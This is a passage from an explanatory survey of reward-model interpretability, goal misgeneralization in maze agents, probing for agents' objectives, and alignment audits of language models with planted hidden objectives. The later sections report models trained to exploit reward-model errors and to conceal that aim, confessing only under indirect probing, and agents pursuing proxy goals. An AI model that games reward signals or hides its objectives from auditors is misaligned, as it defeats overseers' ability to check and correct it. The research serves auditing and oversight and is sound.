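Dividing a score among components in this way is called *attribution*. It measures what each component adds directly to the final vector, but not the component's effects through other components or how those others would respond if it were missing. *Activation patching* measures these effects by replacing a component's activation, rerunning the rest of the network, and recording the change in the score.

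Suppose a response scores 6, with components A and B each adding 3. Both depend on an earlier component, E, which adds nothing directly. If A is missing, B adds 6 instead of 3, but if B is missing, A still adds only 3.

| Component | Attribution | Drop in score when removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 0 | 6 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

An overseer who relied on attribution would overlook E, although the whole score depends on it. Patching one component at a time would make A look irrelevant, even though it contributes half the score in the normal run. Removing A and B together would reveal the backup, because the score would fall by 6 instead of 3. The patching effects add up to 9, which is more than the score, so unlike the attributions they can't be read as shares of it.

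To test a component's role, the overseer can run the model on the better of two responses and replace the component's activation with the one from the worse response. This is an alternative to removing the component, which puts the network in a state that never occurs in practice. If the score drops after the swap, the better response's score depended on the original activation. The reverse swap tests whether the better response's activation is enough to raise the worse response's score.

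Nadaf compared the two measures on all 64 attention and MLP sublayers using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the sublayers in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The average correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so sublayers with large attributions did not tend to have large patching effects.

These averages come from only three pairs per model, because Nadaf patched one helpfulness pair, one correctness pair and one safety pair for each. Attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair on one graphics processor, but patching every sublayer takes about half an hour, so patching all 695 pairs would have taken two weeks per model. Skywork's three correlations ranged from −0.445 to −0.067 and ArmoRM's from −0.282 to 0.125. The significance tests treat the 64 sublayers as the sample, so even a tiny p-value is not evidence about other pairs.

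In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.60, but Nadaf reports that the late MLPs had almost no patching effect. The proposed reason is that parallel paths compensate, as B does for A. That is doubtful for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the head come after it, so no other component can respond to a change in it. Replacing its output at the final token should change the head's output by the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two scores. The effect could be near zero if those contributions were about the same, or if the patch never reached the final token. The patch may not reach it because the library copies activations only up to the length of the shorter text. If the worse response is shorter, the final token of the better one keeps its original activation.

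The largest patching effect in this pair was 30.31, for the MLP in the first layer, while Skywork's average gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair was only 6.4. The library copies activations by position, and the two responses have different words at the same positions, so the patch may have scrambled the text more than it made a good response resemble a bad one. Nadaf warns that patching can create activations the model would never produce, and provides a tool that flags them.

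Attribution and patching differ by definition, so the distinction doesn't depend on this experiment. How far they diverge in a typical reward model is unknown.

The same paper tests for biases by scoring pairs of responses that differ in one respect, such as tone. Each test used one to three pairs, and its result is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If two pairs give changes of −1.0 and −1.1, the result is about −15 because the two numbers are close. The reported value for flattery in ArmoRM is −11.92, and the values for repetition are infinite. Nadaf calls the built-in tests diagnostic and recommends at least 30 pairs for each bias.

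Another experiment extracted directions in activation space for six concepts and added each one to Skywork's activations. The score rose linearly for all six. "Confidence" and "hedging" are near opposites, yet adding one unit of either raised the score by similar amounts, 0.77 and 0.71. The two directions probably share something that neither name describes. The linear increases are also weaker evidence than they look, because the slope for all six concepts is about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with w. The formula for the head would produce this pattern if the additions reached it almost unchanged.

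### Splitting the score into features

A sublayer such as the MLP in layer 29 handles many kinds of information at once, so even a correct ranking of sublayers wouldn't show an overseer which information affected the score. A *sparse autoencoder* divides activations into smaller pieces that people may be able to interpret. Its encoder turns a vector of activations into the strengths of thousands of possible features and sets all but a few to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. People or a language model then read the passages that activate a feature most and guess what it stands for.

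Write fᵢ for the strength of feature i, dᵢ for its direction, c for the decoder's constant, and ε for the part of h that the decoder fails to rebuild. Then

h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + c + ε

r = Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ) + w · c + w · ε + b.

If a feature has a strength of 4 and w · dᵢ = −0.5, it lowers the score by 2. Because w · dᵢ doesn't depend on the text, an overseer can list the features that raise or lower the score most per unit of strength before scoring any responses.

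Training keeps the error ε small overall, but the unexplained term, w · ε, depends only on the part of ε that lies along w. A small error in that direction can affect the score more than a large one elsewhere. The formula also assumes that the features come from the activations the head reads. Features from an earlier layer go through more processing first, and the head's vector doesn't show how that changes them. Nadaf's library can do this calculation, but the paper leaves the experiment for later.

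### Building the features into the reward model

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a design that avoids the reconstruction error by computing the score directly from the features. The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of an ordinary Llama model run on web text. They use only the activations at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because these seem to reflect the whole sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active at a time.

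They then discard the upper half of the language model and the decoder, and attach a linear head to the encoder. With the encoder frozen, they train the head and the lower layers on preference comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss. The score is now

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the end of the response and wᵢ is its weight in the head. Setting one feature to zero just before the head changes the score by exactly zᵢwᵢ, so attribution and intervention agree at this step. The lower half of the network, which determines when a feature becomes active, is as hard to trace as before. It also goes on training after the encoder is frozen, so a feature may come to stand for something else. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the features from passages that activate them in the finished reward model.

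GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions, and many fit the weights. Features for insults and for advice on committing crimes have negative weights, while features for calculation and for ethical considerations have positive ones. But the example passages show that short descriptions can hide a lot. One passage for the "ethical considerations" feature is just a polite closing line that invites further questions. Another feature, for numerical problem-solving, has a positive weight and is active on two passages that appear to finish the same calculation but give different answers, 2,496 and 2,508 joules, so at least one must be wrong. The feature seems to detect calculation, whether or not it is correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training can't guarantee features that match the concepts people care about.

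The largest version of SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, the highest in the comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, and the Skywork model in Nadaf's study scored 71.8. SARM did worse than Skywork on safety, at 91.3 against 94.2, and slightly worse on factuality. Its biggest advantage was in the Ties category, at 79.6 against 71.7. When the researchers replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the overall score fell to 68.4, so the pretrained features improved accuracy and the gain didn't come only from extra parameters.

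Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could steer the reward by changing a weight. They chose the feature most closely associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else, including bad responses to the same prompts. Under the formula, changing the weight can't affect scores where the feature is inactive, so the result is evidence that this feature is active mostly on good responses to safety prompts. They tested only one feature and didn't train a policy on the altered reward.

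### Finding features in an ordinary reward model

SARM requires developers to train a new reward model. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, worked with reward models of the usual design. They trained two small ones on about 102,000 pairs of responses labelled for safety, and then trained sparse autoencoders on activations from three quarters of the way through each network. They compared how strongly each feature was active on the responses that the labels preferred and on those they rejected:

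sᵢ = (preferred − rejected) / (preferred + rejected + C).

Here "preferred" and "rejected" are the feature's total strength on each group of responses. C is the average across features of the two totals added together, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme values. If a feature totals 300 on preferred responses and 100 on rejected ones, and C is 100, its value is 0.4. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the maximum rating.

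To test these features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs in which the preferred response was most clearly the safer one. They reversed the labels on those pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data, starting from the same Llama language models they had used for the original two reward models. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench after they reversed 5% of the labels.

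| How they chose the pairs | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Choosing pairs by the safety features damaged safety judgements the most and left the chat scores intact. The researchers also improved the data by removing the 4% of pairs at the other end of the same ranking, which raised safety accuracy to 94.2 for the smaller model and 96.5 for the larger.

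These results show that the features identify pairs that matter for safety. They are weaker evidence about how the original reward model reaches its scores, because the experiment changed the training data and did not alter any features inside that model. The value sᵢ measures how well a feature separates the two groups of responses, but the last quarter of the network might not use that feature.

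The top-ranked feature shows why overseers need to check the descriptions. It was more active on the preferred responses, with a value of 0.59, even though GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. An overseer who read only that description might wrongly expect the feature to lower the score. Perhaps the feature responds to any mention of harmful subjects, including refusals that name the harm.

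Two studies use features for more specific purposes. *SteerRM* (2026) compares responses that differ only in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the model scores a response, without retraining. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trains a small classifier on features from layer 12 to detect unstable preferences, and trains the same classifier on the raw activations for comparison. This comparison is useful because the encoder computes the features from those activations, so features may make a fault easier to read or easier for a small classifier to learn, but they can't add information.

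### Reward models that outsiders can't open

All of these methods need access that outsiders rarely have. Reading the score layer by layer, dividing it among components and patching those components require the model's weights, and using a sparse autoencoder requires its activations. As Nadaf points out, outsiders therefore can't apply these methods to the proprietary reward models that leading AI companies use in training. A company could publish the ratings behind a multi-objective score and how much each one counts, but outsiders still couldn't check inside the model what each rating responds to.

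If a company let outsiders submit responses and see the scores, they could still use methods that only edit text, such as the explainer that He and colleagues trained. Without that access, they can only study open models and hope that the results carry over. Christian and colleagues found, using one-word answers, that reward models trained on identical data can inherit different values from their base models, so results from one model may not hold for another.

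## Looking for the objective inside the agent

An overseer who understands a learned reward function perfectly knows what training rewarded. The agent may still pursue something else that earned the same reward in every training situation. The household robot that cleared away white objects was an invented example, but researchers have produced real examples in simple video games, then examined the insides of the trained networks to look for what the agents were pursuing.

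### One reward, several goals

After CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved it to random squares, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained networks with the cheese at random squares in a region around the corner, so going straight to the corner didn't always lead to it. The networks kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Researchers still use mazes of this kind, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which credits the idea to Evan Hubinger in 2019.

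In a second maze, the misleading cue was colour. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random each time. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In 102 tests, leaving out those where the line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in every training maze, so training did not favour either.

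A proxy doesn't have to match the reward perfectly. In another game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

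More varied training helps. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The CoinRun agent also shows that two parts of one system can learn different goals. Its training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the return the agent can expect from what it sees. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just in front of the wall, but the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. An overseer who had read the critic correctly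 would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### What reward does to an agent

The alignment researcher Alexander Turner argued in 2022 that people misunderstand reward when they assume that a trained agent wants it. In the usual methods for training a policy network, reward enters only through the weight update. In its simplest form the update is

Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ is the network's weights, η is a small step size, and A is how much better the return was than expected. The last factor is the direction that makes action a more probable in state s. Suppose the mouse reaches a junction where both the cheese and the corner lie to the right. It goes right, finds the cheese, and A is positive. The update makes going right more probable, which it can do by strengthening a computation that heads for cheese or one that heads for the corner. The formula doesn't require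 the network to represent the reward or what the reward was meant to stand for. Turner concludes that reward shapes an agent's goals without necessarily becoming one of them.

The CoinRun critic is striking evidence for this view. Its whole job was to predict reward, yet it learned to respond to the wall.

One reply is that training also selects among goals. When heading for the corner and heading for the cheese lead to different returns, the updates favour the one with the higher return, so enough variety in training should remove every goal that doesn't closely follow the reward. The experiments with scattered coins and cheese support this reply, but training can only select between goals whose returns differ in the training levels. The reward function was the same in the narrow and the varied levels, so an overseer could not have worked out from it which agent had learned to look for coins.

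A second reply concerns agents that plan. Some systems are designed to search for the actions that a learned predictor expects to earn the most reward, so predicted reward is their objective. A policy network might also develop its own search process during training, which would need some criterion to direct it. Researchers who look for internal objectives suspect, but haven't established, that any agent capable of long-term deceptive planning would have to contain such a criterion. A language model trained on text about reinforcement learning could also represent its own reward and aim for it. These replies don't establish what a given agent has learned, so an overseer has to examine the agent to find out.

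### Reading object locations with probes

Researchers can examine it with a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict a fact, such as the position of the cheese, from a network's activations. In 2023, Colognese and Arun Jose used probes on three maze networks with the same architecture. The first pursued cheese, the second went to the top right corner, and the third had untrained, random weights.

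They predicted from their theory of objectives, before running the probes, that the cheese's position would be easier to read in the later layers of the cheese-seeking network than in those of the other two. Unlike a network that heads for the corner, one that sees the whole maze and heads for the cheese without backtracking has to use the cheese's position. The prediction held in the middle and later layers. The probes beat their baseline even on the random network, probably because its layers pass much of the picture forward.

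In the second experiment, the mazes also contained a red gem. Colognese and Jose predicted, again correctly, that the positions of the cheese and the mouse would stay readable in the later layers of the cheese-seeking network, but that the position of the gem, which was irrelevant to reaching the cheese, would not. The difficulty of reading the gem's position from the picture is unlikely to explain this result. It was harder to read than the cheese's, but the mouse's was harder still, and the later layers tracked the mouse well. The probes also read the gem's position about as well in the cheese-seeking network as in the random one.

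They then described how an overseer could use such scores. The overseer would let the agent take one action in each of 1,500 mazes, train probes on the recorded activations, and shut the agent down if the gem was easier to read from them than the cheese. The overseer would need a list of possible targets in advance. The method also couldn't distinguish an agent that seeks the gem from one that avoids it, because both need to track its location. It wouldn't have caught the corner-seeking network either, since all the networks tracked the top right corner.

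### Information that a network contains and information that it uses

Colognese and Jose first described probe scores as a stand-in for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A reader objected that this couldn't be right. The activations are computed from the picture, and a rule called the data processing inequality states that processing can't add information about the input:

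I(cheese; activations) ≤ I(cheese; picture).

If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of four squares, the picture contains 2 bits of information about its position. No layer can contain more than that, and a layer that records only whether the cheese is on the left or right contains only 1 bit. Yet the probes predicted the mouse's position poorly from the picture and well from later layers, so their scores must reflect something other than mutual information.

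A probe measures how easily a model of the probe's type can extract the information. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1 at random, and the cheese is on the left when they match and on the right when they differ. The two activations together determine the side exactly. A linear probe, which can only compare a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, can't get all four combinations right, but a small neural network can. Colognese and Jose added a note accepting the objection and said they were still looking for the right notion to use instead.

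The experiments still show that training made the cheese's position easier to read in the network that needed it, but not that the network acts on what the probe reads. For example, a network might have one activation for the side the cheese is on and another for the side the gem is on, and its policy might multiply the first by 2 and the second by 0. A probe could read both positions perfectly, but changing the gem's activation would never change an action. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, someone has to change that information and see what the agent does.

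### Moving the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a 3.5-million-parameter network from Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments. Turner supervised the project. During the network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares.

They first studied its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and a statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The mouse was more likely to reach cheese that was close to the top right corner or a short walk from the point where the paths split. Straight-line distance from that point also mattered, even between mazes where the walk was equally long. An agent that only maximized its discounted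 return would respond to the length of the walk, not the straight-line distance, so the network seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks.

A layer halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers looked through the channels while moving the cheese and found 11 in which a patch of positive activations moved with it. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels affect behaviour only by carrying the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else.

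A second measurement was less clear. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, swapping the 11 cheese-tracking channels changed the action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese positions matched and by 1.26% when the position was random. Swapping 11 other randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%. The cheese-tracking channels therefore also carry something besides the position of the cheese, or at least the swap disturbs the network in other ways.

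In the best-known result, Mini and colleagues changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The activation was in channel 55, one of the 11, where the value at the cheese is normally about 0.6. When they set an activation elsewhere in the channel to 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this control, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path there. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are averages per move, not success rates. If each move had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive by wandering. Control was weakest for squares far from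 the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

It is also unclear whether these edits change what the agent wants or only what it sees. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the *cheese vector*. Subtracting it at every step lowered the median probability of heading for the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding it had no effect, although this should have strengthened the agent's desire for cheese if the vector represented that desire. The vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the original maze. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese. The researchers therefore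 think that subtracting it mostly hides the cheese at one location.

The same doubt applies to channel 55. Editing it can make the network act as if the cheese were elsewhere, which shows that the cheese's position guides the network's behaviour. It doesn't show why the mouse heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others, which an overseer would need to know to predict where the mouse will go.

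### A language model in a grid world

Project Telos, a research project led by Mario Giulianelli of University College London, has studied the question in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids written as text. Here the prompt set the goal, which was to reach a certain square.

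The share of the agent's moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the agent wasn't just heading for a particular corner. It succeeded in every run where it needed a key to open a door, but when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

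They then used probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid. Each probe received a square's coordinates and the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model started reasoning, and predicted whether the square held a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing. A small neural network got about 70% of squares right, while a linear probe got at most about 39%, so the activations seem to hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't extract. The reconstructed maps were blurred. They usually marked the true goal, but at most 30% of the squares marked as the goal were correct. The square rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the true one.

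Arghal and colleagues used these maps to check whether the agent's mistakes made sense from its own point of view. Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from the lack of a goal. The 57.9% figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid often lie on a shortest path, so even a random move has a good chance of looking right on any map. Over all moves, the real grid fitted the agent's behaviour better than the map did, with 86.9% of moves optimal on the grid and 82.5% on the map. The map did better once the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but part of that gain is automatic, because each extra position gives a move another chance to count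 as right.

The timing of the reading also matters. After the model reasoned about its move, the maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before the reasoning, this probe predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. An overseer may therefore learn more about where such an agent is heading by reading it before it reasons, while a reading taken afterwards is better for predicting its next step.

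Arghal and colleagues' interventions produced much weaker results than those in the maze network. They took activations from a prompt in which the agent or the goal was on a different square and patched them into the original run. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect. The action probabilities changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model stores its goal. The researchers suspect that the information is spread over many layers and positions. The map at the probed tokens could also be a copy that the model doesn't use, and these preliminary experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

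### Testing probes on networks with known rewards

A failed probe is hard to interpret when nobody knows what it should have found. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk on work in progress, Garriga-Alonso (2023) proposed building small models with a reward embedded in them and checking whether probes could recover it. It was so easy to see how his first models planned that he came to consider them unrealistic.

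He was therefore repeating a 2019 DeepMind study by training a network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The DeepMind networks solved more levels when given extra time to process the first position before moving, although they had never trained with such a pause, which suggests that they improve a plan step by step. Garriga-Alonso hypothesized that the network contains several candidate plans and an evaluation of each. If a probe could read the evaluations, an overseer could see which outcomes the network ranks highly as well as where things are. Arghal and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Bush and colleagues and one by Taufeeque and colleagues, that found planning in networks other than language models.

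Overseers can't tell what a Sokoban network pursues from its training reward alone, just as they couldn't tell what the mouse pursued from its reward for cheese. A model with an objective built in by hand is a better test of a probe because overseers can compare the probe's result with the known objective. Garriga-Alonso left out language models because their goals seemed hard to probe for, but researchers have since trained language models to conceal an objective so that others can try to find it.

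### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is any such answer for an ordinary agent. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well some formal model of goals fits the system, and several models may fit equally well.

Their first difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. Adding a condition to a description gives another goal that may fit the same behaviour just as well. In the real case of the agent that preferred the yellow gem, "reach the yellow line" and "reach something yellow" described its behaviour in the training mazes equally well. The test with the gem still doesn't distinguish "something yellow" from "something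 yellow and small".

Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal misgeneralization can identify only goals on its list of candidates. The test compares how well two kinds of model predict an agent's path: agents that each seek some reward, and fixed rules that seek nothing. In a small grid, it gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost. But the candidate goals were all single squares, so the test could not have identified "something yellow" as the goal. The researchers acknowledge that a useful list of candidate goals is generally hard to define.

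A probe trained on one network, or one part of a network, may fail on another, because the two can produce the same goal-directed behaviour in different ways. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. A mouse may reliably find cheese while its network represents only something yellow, because everything yellow in its world is cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, and conclude that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. If so, Colognese's argument that an agent must contain information about its target holds only if "information" is read broadly enough to include a set of habits that happens to lead there.

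To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They grant that the choice of probe may be to blame, although both a linear and a non-linear one failed. The experiment also differs considerably from the maze studies, because a classifier doesn't steer towards anything, and the maze researchers read and changed activations instead of raw weights. Whatever they are called, the 11 channels in the maze network measurably affected where the mouse went.

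Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools, provided people state the assumptions behind them. For safety, they would rather place agents in realistic simulations and watch how their behaviour develops, without attributing goals to them. They accept that a simulation is useful only if it resembles the conditions the agent will meet, which may change. Even an agent that behaves well in every simulation may still behave differently outside, as the CoinRun agents did when the coin moved.

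If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, claims to have found an agent's goal should be narrower. "The network wants cheese" predicts the wrong destination in more than a quarter of the mazes where the paths diverge. A narrower claim is that changing these 11 channels redirects the mouse, mostly to squares near its usual route. Others can check that claim, and it specifies how limited the effect is. An overseer needs to rule out only the descriptions of a goal that would lead to outcomes it would judge differently, so it doesn't have to find the one true description. For example, the difference between wanting cheese and wanting anything yellow matters only when the maze contains another yellow object, such as a gem.

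## Auditing a language model for a hidden objective

An overseer can ask a language model, unlike a maze network, what it is trying to achieve, but the answer may be false. A *hidden objective* is one that a model acts on but doesn't disclose when asked, and an investigation that looks for one is an *alignment audit*. Researchers test audit methods on models in which they have planted an objective.

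### Planting an objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known test, a game run by the AI company Anthropic. One group of researchers, the red team, trained a version of the company's chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four other groups, the blue teams, then investigated the model without knowing what the red team had done.

The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. It trained the model on machine-written documents that described all 52 errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. A model trained this way readily said that it wanted a high score from reward models, so the red team also trained it never to say so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

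The five errors that the red team had held back made it possible to test whether the model had simply learned 47 separate habits. A model with separate habits would know of these errors only from the documents and would have no reason to act on them. The trained model exploited them, along with new errors that the researchers introduced during testing. Anthropic argues that nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly, and that the model must therefore be aiming for a high score.

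The model might instead be imitating the AI systems with these quirks that it read about in the documents, without aiming for any score. In one test with new errors, the researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed a preference for, say, bullet points, and then asked about one of the other articles. Some versions attributed the preference to a reward model, and others to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extra effect of naming a reward model grew by 11 percentage points over Haiku's training. Imitation can't easily explain this, because the documents didn't contain these preferences. But the effect is modest, and would also fit a model that pursues high scores only some of the time.

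Turner argued that a trained agent need not have reward as its goal. The red team's model did come to pursue reward, but only after the red team had taught it in detail what reward models score highly. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this result.

### What the four teams found

All four blue teams could question the model, but their access otherwise varied, and one team received none of the training data. After a period of free investigation, the red team told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other bad behaviours with the same cause. To answer correctly, a team had to explain that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and had to identify the 52 errors.

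Three teams succeeded. The team that failed was the one without the training data.

Auditors who talked with the model found many quirks but not their cause. For example, the model might include chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, say something vague about depth of flavour. Some indirect approaches worked better. In a self-assessment of its personality, the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its reply with text that looked like the opening of a private notepad, it sometimes went on to remind itself not to mention reward models.

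The best-performing team read the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through the features active on it. Within 90 minutes, the search led to the documents about reward-model errors. These documents were a very small part of the training data, but finding them was the breakthrough for all three successful teams. With the documents, a team could read the errors listed there or ask the model for everything it knew about errors in reward models.

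The quirks share no subject and don't benefit the user. The model's excuse for its sushi recipe, depth of flavour, can't explain why it also urges people to vote or quotes the population of every country it mentions. The first evidence of a connection comes from the model's features, some of which are active both on descriptions of the quirks and on documents about reward models. According to those documents, every quirk on the list earns a high score. An auditor who supposes that the model is optimizing for that score can predict unnoticed quirks and test the predictions by asking for a poem or some computer code. The hardest test uses the five held-back errors, because training never reinforced the model for exploiting them.

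Anthropic later tested whether the team had needed the features. It gave the same sentence about concerning behaviours to a search program that ranks training documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and the program found the documents as well as the features had. The sentence and the documents both concern AI systems that misbehave, so the features may have picked up that resemblance instead of revealing something the model was concealing.

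The features did better than the search program in a second comparison. Given an omelette recipe containing chocolate, the search program returned only other recipes. Some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were related to reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and established that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. The probe studies of maze networks lacked this kind of causal evidence.

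Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and doesn't expect a small set of documents to explain what is wrong with a real model. The game is better evidence for the value of training data than for the value of inspecting the model's internals, since the only team that failed was the one without the data.

### An open copy of the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could practise auditing it. They used the same documents but trained the behaviour with a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. For each prompt they sampled six responses and counted how many of the fictional errors each one exploited. They then paired the two responses that exploited the most errors with the two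 that exploited the fewest.

| | 2025 game | Open replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Errors trained and held back | 47 and 5 | 46 and 5 |
| Training after the documents | Supervised examples and reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Mentions reward-model errors when writing the user's side of a chat | 1.2% of samples | Near zero |
| Mentions them when continuing a text about "the assistant" | 11.4% of samples | Near zero |
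| Human auditing teams | Four | None |

The model again exploited the errors held back from training, but how much it did so depended on the training method. When the researchers trained it only on high-scoring responses, without low-scoring ones to compare them with, it exploited those errors less than it had after reading the documents. They suspect that some training examples missed opportunities to exploit the held-back errors, which taught the model to ignore them. Even with DPO, the model favoured the preferences of reward models only slightly more than other preferences in the test with news articles, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The case for a single general objective is therefore weaker here than for Haiku.

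The replication hides its objective better. Before the final stage of training, an automated interrogator often got the model to confess. After that stage, the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator was given the secret or could write the beginning of the model's reply.

The researchers then looked at a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on the ordinary Llama model. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the audited model's replies, they found one that fired when the model quoted a country's population, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The feature also fired on the documents about reward models. In the original Llama, however, it usually fired on text about chemistry and technology, including machine learning, so an auditor who didn't already know the hidden objective might have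 dismissed it. The researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team, and they didn't test whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human auditing teams are scarce, and they can't repeat the same audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to investigate. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

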